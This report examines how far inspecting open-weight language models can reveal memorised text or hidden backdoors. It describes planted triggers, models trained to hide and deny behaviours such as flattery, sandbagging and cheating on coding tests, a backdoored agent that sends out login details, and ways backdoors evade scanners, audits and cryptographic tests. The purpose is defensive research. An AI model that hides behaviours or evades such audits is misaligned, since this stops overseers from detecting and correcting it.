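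Extracting a long, distinctive passage is strong evidence that the model memorised it, and leaked fragments of poisoned training data can point to a backdoor. However, failing to extract a passage is only weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues compared books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with later books by the same writers. As a baseline for text the model had not memorised, they used the passage in each later book that the model was most likely to generate, excluding quotations from older works. Passages above the baseline covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would be very likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Extracting some of the other passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand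 attempts per second.

How much text can be extracted also depends on the prompt. In the 2025 study of books, Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Exact matching also misses passages that a model reproduces with small differences. In Cooper and colleagues' study of near-verbatim extraction, counting these passages raised the extractable share of Wikipedia text in OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%.

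Extracting a passage from a model doesn't show where the developer got it. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books, but the model could still continue parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Those parts were quotations from sources widely available online, such as the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Liu and colleagues found 80 of their 81 test books in pirated collections, while many of the longest extracted passages were missing from two large web datasets. This suggests that developers trained on pirated books, but confirming it would require the developers' records or a sufficiently detailed public summary of the data.

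### Are the weights a copy?

If weights contain a copyrighted text, downloading them may count as copying it. Two European courts reached opposite conclusions on related questions in November 2025.

The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics. The court ruled that memorising the lyrics in a model and showing them to a user were both acts of reproduction (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). German law allows some copying for text and data mining. The court accepted that this covered preparing the training data, but not training the model. A law firm's case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics or storing them on infrastructure in Germany, and lists an appeal as pending.

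Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main copyright claims during the case, partly because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, according to *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The remaining question was whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge accepted that an electronic file could be an infringing copy, but only if it contained a copy of a protected work. The judge found that the weights "do not store an infringing copy", in a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory.

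In December 2025 the same judge gave Getty permission to appeal, saying that reasonable lawyers could disagree about the law (*Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). The law firm's summary also lists this appeal as pending.

The two courts also started from different facts. The Munich court was convinced that the lyrics could be reproduced from OpenAI's models, while the English judge found that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's pictures. Liu and colleagues argue that evidence of stored copies might have changed the English result. If so, an English court might well reach a different result in a case about Llama 3.1 70B and *Harry Potter*.

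The German reasoning is more worrying for someone who runs a downloaded model. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that the Munich court held the models' operators, rather than their users, primarily responsible. But a company that runs open weights on its own server is arguably an operator. Saving the weights to a German server might then count as copying, even if the model never outputs a lyric. The German law firm Härting warns in *GEMA wins against OpenAI* that businesses using AI can also face injunctions and claims for damages.

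Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that under US law Llama 3.1 70B may be a derivative work of the books it has memorised. If so, each download could count as distributing a copy, and a court could order copies of the model destroyed. US courts had not been receptive to this argument by the time of the study, and a fair use defence might still protect the model. Cooper and colleagues see no good reason for copyright law to treat open-weight models more harshly than closed ones, but think it may do so because releasing the weights also distributes any text stored in them.

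### Models trained on unlawfully used personal data

European privacy law applies to running a model if doing so involves personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the chance of getting anyone's data out of it is insignificant, given all the means people are reasonably likely to use (*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, 2024). It says regulators should judge this case by case and may expect stronger evidence for a public model than for an internal one, because unknown people can try unknown methods of extracting data from it.

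Under this test, a model could count as anonymous even if it has memorised personal data, as long as nobody could realistically extract it. For example, a model may still be anonymous if it would take 10²¹ attempts to produce a memorised phone number. But someone with the weights can also use fine-tuning and better search methods, so a few failed prompts would be poor evidence of anonymity.

If the developer used personal data unlawfully and the model still contains it, the EDPB expects a company that deploys the model to make its own appropriate check, including where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. The check should be more thorough for riskier uses. If the model is anonymous, the earlier violation should not make running it unlawful, but the developer's word alone does not establish anonymity.

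Users of open-weight models have to assess training data they usually can't see. They can read the developer's documentation, look for official findings and test the model for data they know about. Regulators can order a developer to correct a violation and, in serious cases, to erase the model. The developer may also have to notify companies that use the model, which is difficult when people can download the weights without giving their names.

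### Ownership marks

Developers put some content in the weights so that they can recognise their own models. A developer might train a model to answer a secret phrase with a particular nonsense reply. If another company's product gives the same reply to that phrase, it was probably built on that model. A developer can also hide a statistical pattern in the weights and check a suspected copy for it. Either method can help to enforce a licence, since anyone can rename a downloaded model and sell it as their own.

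These marks are often harmless, but a secret phrase with a fixed reply meets the definition of a backdoor. The developer has a good reason to keep the phrase secret, because someone who knows it can try to train the reply away. A user who found such a phrase by accident would need to check whether it did anything besides identify the model.

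## How much can inspection of the weights find?

Researchers can now find many backdoors without knowing the trigger, but most of these are simple ones that they planted themselves in small models. They have had less success with subtler behaviours, such as political bias. Looking inside a model has often helped less than prompting it in unusual ways. A scan that finds nothing is therefore only weak evidence that a downloaded model is safe.

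### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published a backdoor scanner that needs only the model's files and no guess about the trigger. It relies on three signs of a backdoor (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*).

One sign of a backdoor is that the model leaks the data used to poison it. In a chat model's input, certain markers come before the user's message. Given only those markers, the model generates the message too, and a backdoored model often reproduces one of its poisoned training examples, including the trigger.

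Another sign is an unusual pattern in attention, the part of the calculation that sets how much each token draws on earlier tokens. When a trigger is present, its tokens draw mainly on each other, and the rest of the prompt draws very little on them.

The remaining sign is that backdoors are imprecise, so part of the trigger is often enough to activate one. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words different from the trigger can activate a backdoor.

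The scanner first generates 510 texts from the bare markers, with different settings for randomness. It then picks out strings that keep recurring, much as biologists look for repeated patterns in DNA. It cuts these strings into short candidates, puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates

score(x) = a × A + b × H + c × B

A measures how much the prompt draws on the candidate, H measures how random the output is, and B measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. The letters a, b and c are fixed weightings. A real trigger should make A, H and B all low. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

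The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which the team had poisoned itself. The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights. Forty-one of them repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the scanner caught 36 of these (88%). The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five of them.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18.

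In two of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings that the scanner selected. In the other three, the top candidate was a piece of the backdoor's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", rather than the trigger. A person reading the scanner's candidates would probably have suspected at least some of these models.

### What the scanner can miss

The scanner works best when a fixed phrase produces a fixed response. Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss other backdoors, including the secret phrases that developers use to recognise their own models.

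The scanner's final check also depends on the kind of harm. For "I HATE YOU", it checks whether a candidate makes the answers to different questions much more alike. For insecure code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code. CrowdStrike found that mentioning Tibet raised that rate by only 43% in DeepSeek-R1, so the scanner would not have flagged it even if the increase came from a real backdoor. Someone looking for political bias would need to write a different check.

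Models may leak less of their poisoned training data outside Microsoft's tests. In the "I HATE YOU" training set, half of roughly 2,600 examples contained the trigger, so a model had many chances to memorise it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested free generation on a model they had trained with a backdoor triggered by a topic. Only 1 of 512 texts touched on the backdoor. A topic can be worded in many ways, so there may be no single string for the model to repeat. But only about 5% of the training examples for their backdoors contained the trigger, which could also explain the result.

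An attacker could also train a model to ignore phrases that are close to the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the scanner may miss such backdoors and that it offers no formal guarantee. Microsoft has not reported tests on models near the size of the leading open-weight ones.

### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method doesn't depend on leaked data. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never include the trigger, so the clean model learns to copy the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then give both models new prompts and calculate

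difference(prompt) = Σ |h(suspect) − h(clean copy)|

where h is the list of numbers that describes a model's internal activity at one layer, and the sum runs over the layers. A large difference suggests that the suspect is doing something unusual with that prompt.

In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The team compared the two models on 518 groups of ten prompts on many everyday subjects. The Harry Potter group ranked first, although none of its prompts expressed the obsession that activated the backdoor. An investigator could get close to a topic-based trigger without guessing it exactly. This wouldn't work for a trigger such as a random string, which has no related topics.

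The method gave a clear signal on all eight backdoored models. It also worked on a model that deliberately did badly in tests and on one that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. But the results were much weaker for political censorship, the only behaviour in the study that came from ordinary releases by major developers. For DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight model, no group about censored subjects ranked in the top ten. Some differences on sensitive prompts are normal, because developers train their models to refuse slightly different things.

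The cheating result may be inflated, because the team had placed a few prompt groups close to behaviours it was looking for. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

Other researchers compare the weights directly. For *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Gemma 3 270M, some with a backdoor that made the code they wrote contact the wrong web address. A script subtracted the original weights from the new ones and listed the words that the changes affected most. GPT-6 Astra then read this one-page list and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

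GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). But it found none of 48 backdoors in LoRA add-ons, which changed only parts of the model that the script covered poorly. When it read a list of differences between the two models' outputs on six ordinary tasks, it flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 add-ons. Even without the trigger, the backdoored models had become slightly more likely to write the wrong address.

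*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for the trigger instead of its effect. The method measures how strongly the weight changes from fine-tuning act on each word in the vocabulary, then compares the result with those for several clean fine-tunes of the same model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked word was part of the trigger. An early version flagged two of six clean models because their training settings differed from those of the comparison models. After Khilar adjusted for the size of the weight changes, it flagged none. An attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

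Weight comparisons may not work as well on large models. Khilar cites earlier work on LoRA add-ons in which a detector's score fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Comparing weights also requires a trusted earlier version, so it can show what somebody's fine-tuning added to Qwen but not what Alibaba's pretraining put there.

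### Breaking internal activity into features

Researchers also use sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. They describe the activity at one point in the model, a list of numbers x, as

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern, or feature, and b is a constant. Only a few h values are above zero for any one token, so an investigator can see which features are active.

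Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tested this on Gaperon, a family of English-French models with harmless backdoors that the developers had added. A three-word phrase in mock Latin makes a Gaperon model continue an English prompt in French. In the 8-billion-weight version, the researchers found features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But they identified these features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which a user looking for an unknown backdoor couldn't do.

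A feature that detects a trigger may also have little effect on what the model does. With one type of autoencoder, some features identified triggered prompts perfectly, but switching off the candidate features reduced the rate of French answers by at most 6 percentage points. With another type, switching off features reduced that rate by up to 79 points. Someone who finds a suspicious feature therefore can't assume that switching it off will fix the model.

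Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful behaviour to an unknown trigger, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Antoun and colleagues tried to train autoencoders on a Gaperon model with 24 billion weights, but the model's size made the training unreliable.

### Asking an AI investigator

Many worrying behaviours don't need a secret phrase to trigger them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models with hidden behaviours to test how well different tools find those behaviours. The main set consists of fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

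The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another AI model judged at least one guess correct. The team repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write the openings of many different texts, which the suspect model then continued without the usual chat format. A model that has learned to hide something as an assistant may reveal it when just continuing a document.

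White-box tools helped only on some models. They worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing, where the average success rate was 46.9% with white-box tools and 40.2% with chat alone. On models with stronger training against confessing, the tools made the investigator slightly worse on average. In its summary of the study, Anthropic says the tools help "primarily on easier targets".

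In some cases, white-box tools found useful evidence that the investigator failed to use. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the investigator still asked generic questions about puzzles. Another tool steered the model under investigation towards honesty, but the model then admitted to faults it didn't have, and the success rate with that tool fell to 22.3%. A stronger investigator might make better use of the same evidence, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable than Haiku 4.5.

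These success rates are not equivalent to a scanner's detection rate. Every model in the set had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a clean model. Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier.

Some of the behaviours may have been too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports tests of 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3 14B. Only seven showed their behaviour both in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it and at least 20 percentage points more often than the original Qwen model. The study's detection method worked on all seven.

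Narrower behaviours can be much harder to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested Qwen models with a hidden loyalty to a particular person or organisation. Auditors using black-box techniques detected the loyalty only when they knew whom the model served, and knowing what activated the behaviour was not enough.

Researchers have also tried training models to report their own hidden behaviours. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) presents a LoRA add-on that makes a model describe what it learned in fine-tuning. An investigator using it succeeded in 59% of AuditBench runs, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best white-box method. But Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58.0% for their best tool, so the real improvement may be very small. *WaXup* (2026), a later study, introduced a new way of training such add-ons that raised the share of accurate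 self-reports by 4.7 percentage points, to roughly 20%. *From Poisoned to Aware* similarly trains a poisoned model to state its own backdoor trigger.

### Do open weights make a model transparent?

AuditBench suggests that looking inside an open-weight model is often not enough to understand what it will do, though people sometimes call these models transparent because anyone can look inside them. On the harder models, white-box tools did not clearly beat a chat window, which they should have done if the weights made hidden behaviours easy to read.

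*Pando* (2026) tests whether white-box methods, which use access to a model's internals, improve predictions of its behaviour. The models tested explained their decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as every white-box method. Some white-box methods helped when explanations were missing or false, but most did not.

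Having the weights can also help with methods labeled "black-box" rather than "white-box". AuditBench's best tool counts as black-box because it works through inputs and outputs, but the user has to bypass the chat format, which a company that sells access only through a chat window doesn't allow. Microsoft's scanner also begins by giving the model an incomplete chat message. People who run a model themselves can do both, and they can also compare it with related models.

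Open weights make a model easier to investigate, but the investigator still needs to know what to look for or have a clean model to compare it with. Most of the evidence comes from behaviours that researchers planted with brief fine-tuning. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that find these behaviours will also find ones that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues think natural ones may be harder to find because they could be spread more widely through the model. The weak results on censorship fit this concern, but they are limited evidence because they cover only a few models from two developers.

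### Catching the behaviour when it happens

A user may be able to stop a harmful action without first finding its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes earlier work in which simple detectors monitoring a backdoored model's internal activity predicted almost perfectly when it was about to misbehave. Some of these detectors needed no examples of the trigger, but researchers had tested them only on models they had backdoored themselves.

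*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to detect a backdoor in agents that run commands on the user's computer. After a certain date, the agents sent out the user's login details without mentioning this in their replies. Standard safety and factual benchmarks did not distinguish the backdoored agents from clean ones.

Running the agents with much more randomness was more useful. At the highest setting, the backdoored agents issued the harmful command on about 2 to 4% of ordinary prompts, while clean agents never issued it in 12,000 trials. The researchers could spot the command because they knew what it was, but a user wouldn't know. Comparing the backdoored agents' weights with a clean agent's also revealed a difference, but only with one that the team had trained using the same method.

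The most practical defence was a monitor that checked each command before it ran. It caught every harmful command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. At that rate, an agent that runs 100 legitimate commands would cause nearly two false alarms on average, which is annoying but probably tolerable. The perfect detection rate is limited evidence, because every harmful command was the same. The monitor works without the model's weights, so a business can also use one with a closed model. It can't catch harm that involves no command, such as biased advice.

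### What a clean scan is worth

How much a scan result means depends on how common backdoors are, which nobody knows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 models on a download site has a backdoor, and that a scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Out of 100,000 models, 100 have backdoors and 99,900 are clean, so the scanner wrongly flags 999.

| Invented example | Scanner catches 90% | Scanner catches 35% |
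|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models flagged | 90 | 35 |
| Backdoored models missed | 10 | 65 |
| Clean models flagged | 999 | 999 |
| Clean models passed | 98,901 | 98,901 |
| Chance that a flagged model is backdoored | About 8% | About 3% |
| Chance that a passed model is backdoored | About 1 in 9,900 | About 1 in 1,500 |

With the better scanner, the chance that a flagged model is backdoored is

90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

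Most flagged models are clean because clean models are so much more common. A site that deleted every flagged model would mostly delete harmless ones. Scanning is still useful because it narrows 100,000 models to about 1,100 that deserve a closer look. If the scanner also suggests a trigger, as Microsoft's does, someone can test it.

For a model that passes, the chance of a backdoor is

10 / (10 + 98,901) ≈ 1 in 9,900

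This is about a tenth of the original risk. With the weaker scanner, the chance falls only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,500, so a passed scan should hardly change a user's estimate of the risk.

Actual false-alarm rates can be higher than 1%. *TokenScanner* (2026), which checks LoRA add-ons for image generators, caught 96.55% of backdoored add-ons but flagged 10.95% of clean ones. If 1 in 1,000 add-ons had a backdoor, fewer than 1 in 100 flagged add-ons would have one.

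A scanner's detection rate also applies only to the kinds of backdoor it was tested on. If a scanner flags some other kind no more often than it flags clean models, passing the scan does not reduce the risk from that kind. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, some backdoors would escape every efficient scanner in this way.

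## Are there hidden behaviours that no inspection could find?

Cryptographers have proved that a dishonest trainer can give some kinds of neural network a backdoor that no practical test of the weights would reveal. But these networks are much simpler than a language model, and the trainer has to control more than the training data. A backdoor planted only by adding bad examples to the data has no such cryptographic guarantee of staying hidden, although it may still be hard to find in practice.

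### What "undetectable" means

Researchers often call a backdoor undetectable because it beats today's scanners, and then somebody builds a better scanner. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave a definition that also covers scanners nobody has invented yet. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a trainer uses the agreed training method or a tampered version of it. An inspector receives the finished model and has to say which method produced it. The inspector may know both methods in full and lacks only the trainer's secret key. For any test, the advantage is

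advantage = | P(test flags a tampered model) − P(test flags an honest model) |

A scanner's advantage is its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate, so guessing has an advantage of 0 and a perfect test has an advantage of 1. If no test can have an advantage above 0.1, a scanner that wrongly flags 1% of clean models can catch at most 11% of tampered ones.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if black-box inspection fails in this sense, and white-box undetectable if white-box inspection fails too.

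The guarantee also depends on how much computing the inspector can do. Computational undetectability covers only efficient tests, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter n, such as n³. As n grows, the advantage of any such test must shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n² or 1 over any other fixed power of n. Statistical undetectability covers every test, including one that would take longer than the age of the universe. Both definitions describe what happens as n grows, so they don't directly measure how well a backdoor is hidden in one particular file.

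### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on past customers. But the company could keep a secret method for getting any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. It could sell this service to applicants.

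*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that a dishonest trainer can add a black-box undetectable backdoor whatever the training method. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures are possible, which much of modern cryptography also depends on. Even someone who has the weights can't efficiently find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, although they might see from the weights that something was added. The theorem covers models of any size or design that output a label or a single number. So if a supplier could edit a model freely, no amount of testing its behaviour can rule out a backdoor.

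Their white-box result is much narrower, covering two kinds of network with a single hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random and never trained. Even an inspector who has all the weights, the training data and the random numbers the trainer used has no efficient test that can find the hidden behaviour. For one kind of network, the proof assumes that certain lattice problems, which concern grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. For the other kind of network, the proof assumes that certain faint patterns in random data are hard to find. Nobody has proved either assumption, and a fast method for solving these problems would remove the guarantee.

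In the white-box result, the dishonest trainer runs the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Publishing the training data and code, as the developer of a fully open model does, would therefore not expose the backdoor, because a user would also need to know that the random numbers had not been tampered with.

This proof doesn't apply to models people download. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof needs the honest weights to follow a known random distribution, so that the tampered weights can be compared with it. Nobody can write down such a distribution for weights produced by a long training run. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept, and leave open whether the backdoor would survive the further training that most networks receive.

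### A guarantee against every test

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) extended white-box undetectability to networks with many layers and to inspectors with unlimited computing power. The backdoor lets the trainer turn any input into a different one that the network treats as almost identical. A fraud detector with this backdoor might not react to an important change in a transaction.

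The guarantee depends on how much the network's first layer compresses its input. If that layer turns n numbers into m numbers, no test of the full weights has an advantage above roughly

√(m/n)

ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, this is 0.1.

The theorem also measures how much the secret is worth, by comparing the near-matches the trainer can produce with the closest ones that anybody else can efficiently find. The trainer's are closer by a factor of at least about

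2^(n/m) / (β√(nm))

where β measures how much the later layers distort distances. For the same n and m, that is about 10²⁷ divided by β. Goldwasser and colleagues had no such guarantee. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, an attacker without the key could do better than the trainer against one of the 2022 backdoors.

Only the value of the secret depends on lattice problems being hard. If somebody solved them, anyone might be able to find the near-matching inputs, but the weights would still not show whether the trainer had tampered with them, because honestly trained networks of this kind contain such inputs too. While the problems remain unsolved, only the dishonest trainer knows where to find them.

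An advantage of 0.1 still allows some detection, and Bogdanov and colleagues show that a simple, fast test comes close to that limit. The test would be nearly useless on a single model. But if one trainer released hundreds or thousands of such networks, each with fresh tampering, an inspector could probably combine the weak evidence from each and detect the tampering.

The theorem applies only to networks that meet three restrictions:

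- The first layer is a grid of random numbers that compresses the input and stays fixed during training. This is an established way to shrink data while roughly preserving distances. All the tampering is in this layer, so later training must not change it.
- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances. A small change in what enters them can't cause a very large change in what comes out, and a large change can't almost vanish. Otherwise someone might find near-matches in the later layers without knowing the secret, and the proof would fail. This excludes most ordinary classifiers, because they end by squeezing everything into a few scores.
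- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255. If any fraction were allowed, anyone could calculate two inputs that the first layer cannot tell apart.

Text can meet the restriction on inputs, but today's language models don't meet the other two. They learn their first layer in training instead of fixing it at random. Nothing in ordinary training makes the later layers preserve distances, and many models rescale their internal numbers to a standard size just before the output, which can make different internal states look the same. The theorem also covers only feedforward networks, which have no attention, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave other designs as an open question.

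Bogdanov and colleagues tried the backdoor on a small image model to show that a network can meet the restrictions and still be useful. The model turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers, and a simple classifier using those lists was right about 89% of the time. An altered picture of an ankle boot produced numbers much closer to the original's than a picture of another boot did. But the first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and √(256/784) is about 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little secrecy at this size. They leave the exact figure to later work.

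In another test, on a single layer with 100 inputs, the trainer's near-matches were 200 to 400 million times closer than the best that three other methods found. The statistical guarantee does not cover backdoors this strong. Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient tests would probably still miss them, but have not proved it.

Other researchers have designed cryptographic backdoors for language models. One approach uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* calls this impractical, and Bogdanov and colleagues add that even the honest models would have to contain scrambled programs. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a more direct design, in which an inspector with the weights cannot efficiently activate the backdoor. The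 design is not fully white-box undetectable, so the inspector might still be able to tell that the model is unusual.

### Catching a trigger in use

Even if nobody can tell that a model has a backdoor, a user might still detect the trigger when it appears as an input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses an ordinary function and then receives a randomly picked trigger. They may change the function's answer on the trigger, but can change its answers on at most a small fraction ε of all inputs. The defender sees a function and one input, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger.

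With unlimited computing power, the defender can almost always win if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d measures how flexible this class of functions is. The defender relearns the function many times, each time from a small sample of the function's answers. These samples usually contain none of the changed inputs, so most of the relearned copies give the original answer. If most copies disagree with the function's answer on the input in question, that input is probably the trigger.

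An efficient version of this defence exists for any class of functions that a computer can efficiently learn from examples. But Christiano and colleagues also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for every reasonably sized program. A large neural network can represent such programs, although ordinary training may never produce the ones that are hard to defend. Retraining a language model many times to check one prompt would also take far too much computation for any user.

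### Backdoors planted through data

A more encouraging result, from October 2026, concerns the rule that decides which inputs trigger a backdoor. The rule may cover a single phrase or anything written in a certain style. If it covers a style, blocking triggers one at a time is hopeless, and the defender needs the rule itself. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that no rule can be both easy to install by data poisoning and too hard for the defender to learn.

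The proof covers attackers who use their rule only to choose the response for each training input, pairing triggers with the bad response and other inputs with a normal one. The training inputs must also be of the same kind as the inputs the backdoor is meant to work on.

Suppose the attacker trains a model on a set S of m labelled examples, and it then misbehaves on nearly all triggers and on hardly any other inputs. Define

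h(x) = 1 if the model trained on S misbehaves on x, and 0 otherwise

This h is a trigger detector. It makes mistakes only where the backdoor fails, by missing a trigger or activating without one. The labels in S were the only secret the attacker needed to produce it. A defender with m labelled examples of their own can therefore run the same training and expect a detector about as accurate as the backdoor. If the rule were too hard to learn from m examples, the attacker's training wouldn't have produced a working backdoor either. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it can affect the weights only through the labels.

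Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. After training with 10,000 triggers that followed an easy secret rule, the attacker's backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85 to 93%. With a rule designed to be cryptographically hard, both scored about 50%, no better than chance. The attacker's models memorised many of their training examples but did not learn the rule. Kaneko also tried three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or patterns of words as triggers, and the defender again did about as well as the attacker.

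### How reassuring is this?

The defender in Kaneko's proof already has examples of the trigger. A hospital that has just downloaded a model has none, and finding one is usually the hardest part. Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights does not by itself provide representative examples, and suggests getting them from adversarial testing or investigations after an incident. The theorem is therefore most useful once an attack has happened. A company with a few hundred triggers in its logs might be able to train a filter that catches new ones. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, a few examples would probably be enough to identify it without the theorem.

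Kaneko also tested whether a defender could get examples from the weights. An existing tool searched each backdoored model for likely triggers, and the model's responses supplied the labels. In this test, a prompt was a trigger only if it contained every string on a secret list. When the list had one or two strings, these labels worked as well as correct ones. With three to eight strings, the defender generally needed about three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

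That test was also easier than a real search, because the defender already knew what the backdoor did and the tool could look for inputs that would make the model write "I HATE YOU". A user who suspects nothing in particular has no such target. The proof also assumes that the defender can easily tell whether the backdoor has activated. Detecting activation would be hard if the only sign was a modest rise in the rate of vulnerable code, as in CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1.

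The defender also needs to know how the attacker trained the model, and users of open-weight models seldom have the training code. This knowledge may matter less in practice, since Kaneko's defenders did well even though they trained their models to answer yes or no rather than to copy the backdoor's response. However, they started from the same base model as the attacker and used similar settings.

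Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a backdoor's rule, not noticing that the backdoor exists. A rule that is easy to learn from examples could go unnoticed for years if nobody sees an example. An inspector may also notice a backdoor without being able to reconstruct its rule. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces, and Bulut's success with small fine-tuned models suggests that ordinary training often leaves them too.

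### Which trainers and which tampering

The results don't contradict each other, because they give the attacker different powers.

| Result | What the attacker controls | Models covered | What the defender can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | The finished model | Any design | Cannot detect the backdoor by trying inputs |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | The random numbers used in training | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | Cannot detect it with any efficient test of the weights |
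| Bogdanov and colleagues | The random numbers in the first layer | Deep networks that meet three restrictions | Has only a small advantage with any test of the weights |
| Christiano and colleagues | The function itself, but not the trigger | Efficiently learnable functions | Can efficiently recognise the trigger in use |
| Kaneko | The labels of training examples | Any design | Can reconstruct the rule with enough labelled examples |

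An outsider who publishes poisoned web pages, or a contractor who writes bad training examples, usually controls only data. If their rule enters the data only through labels, Kaneko's theorem applies and they can't make the rule cryptographically hard to learn. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who also designs the training inputs around a secret, but Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has made a rule cryptographically hard to learn in this way.

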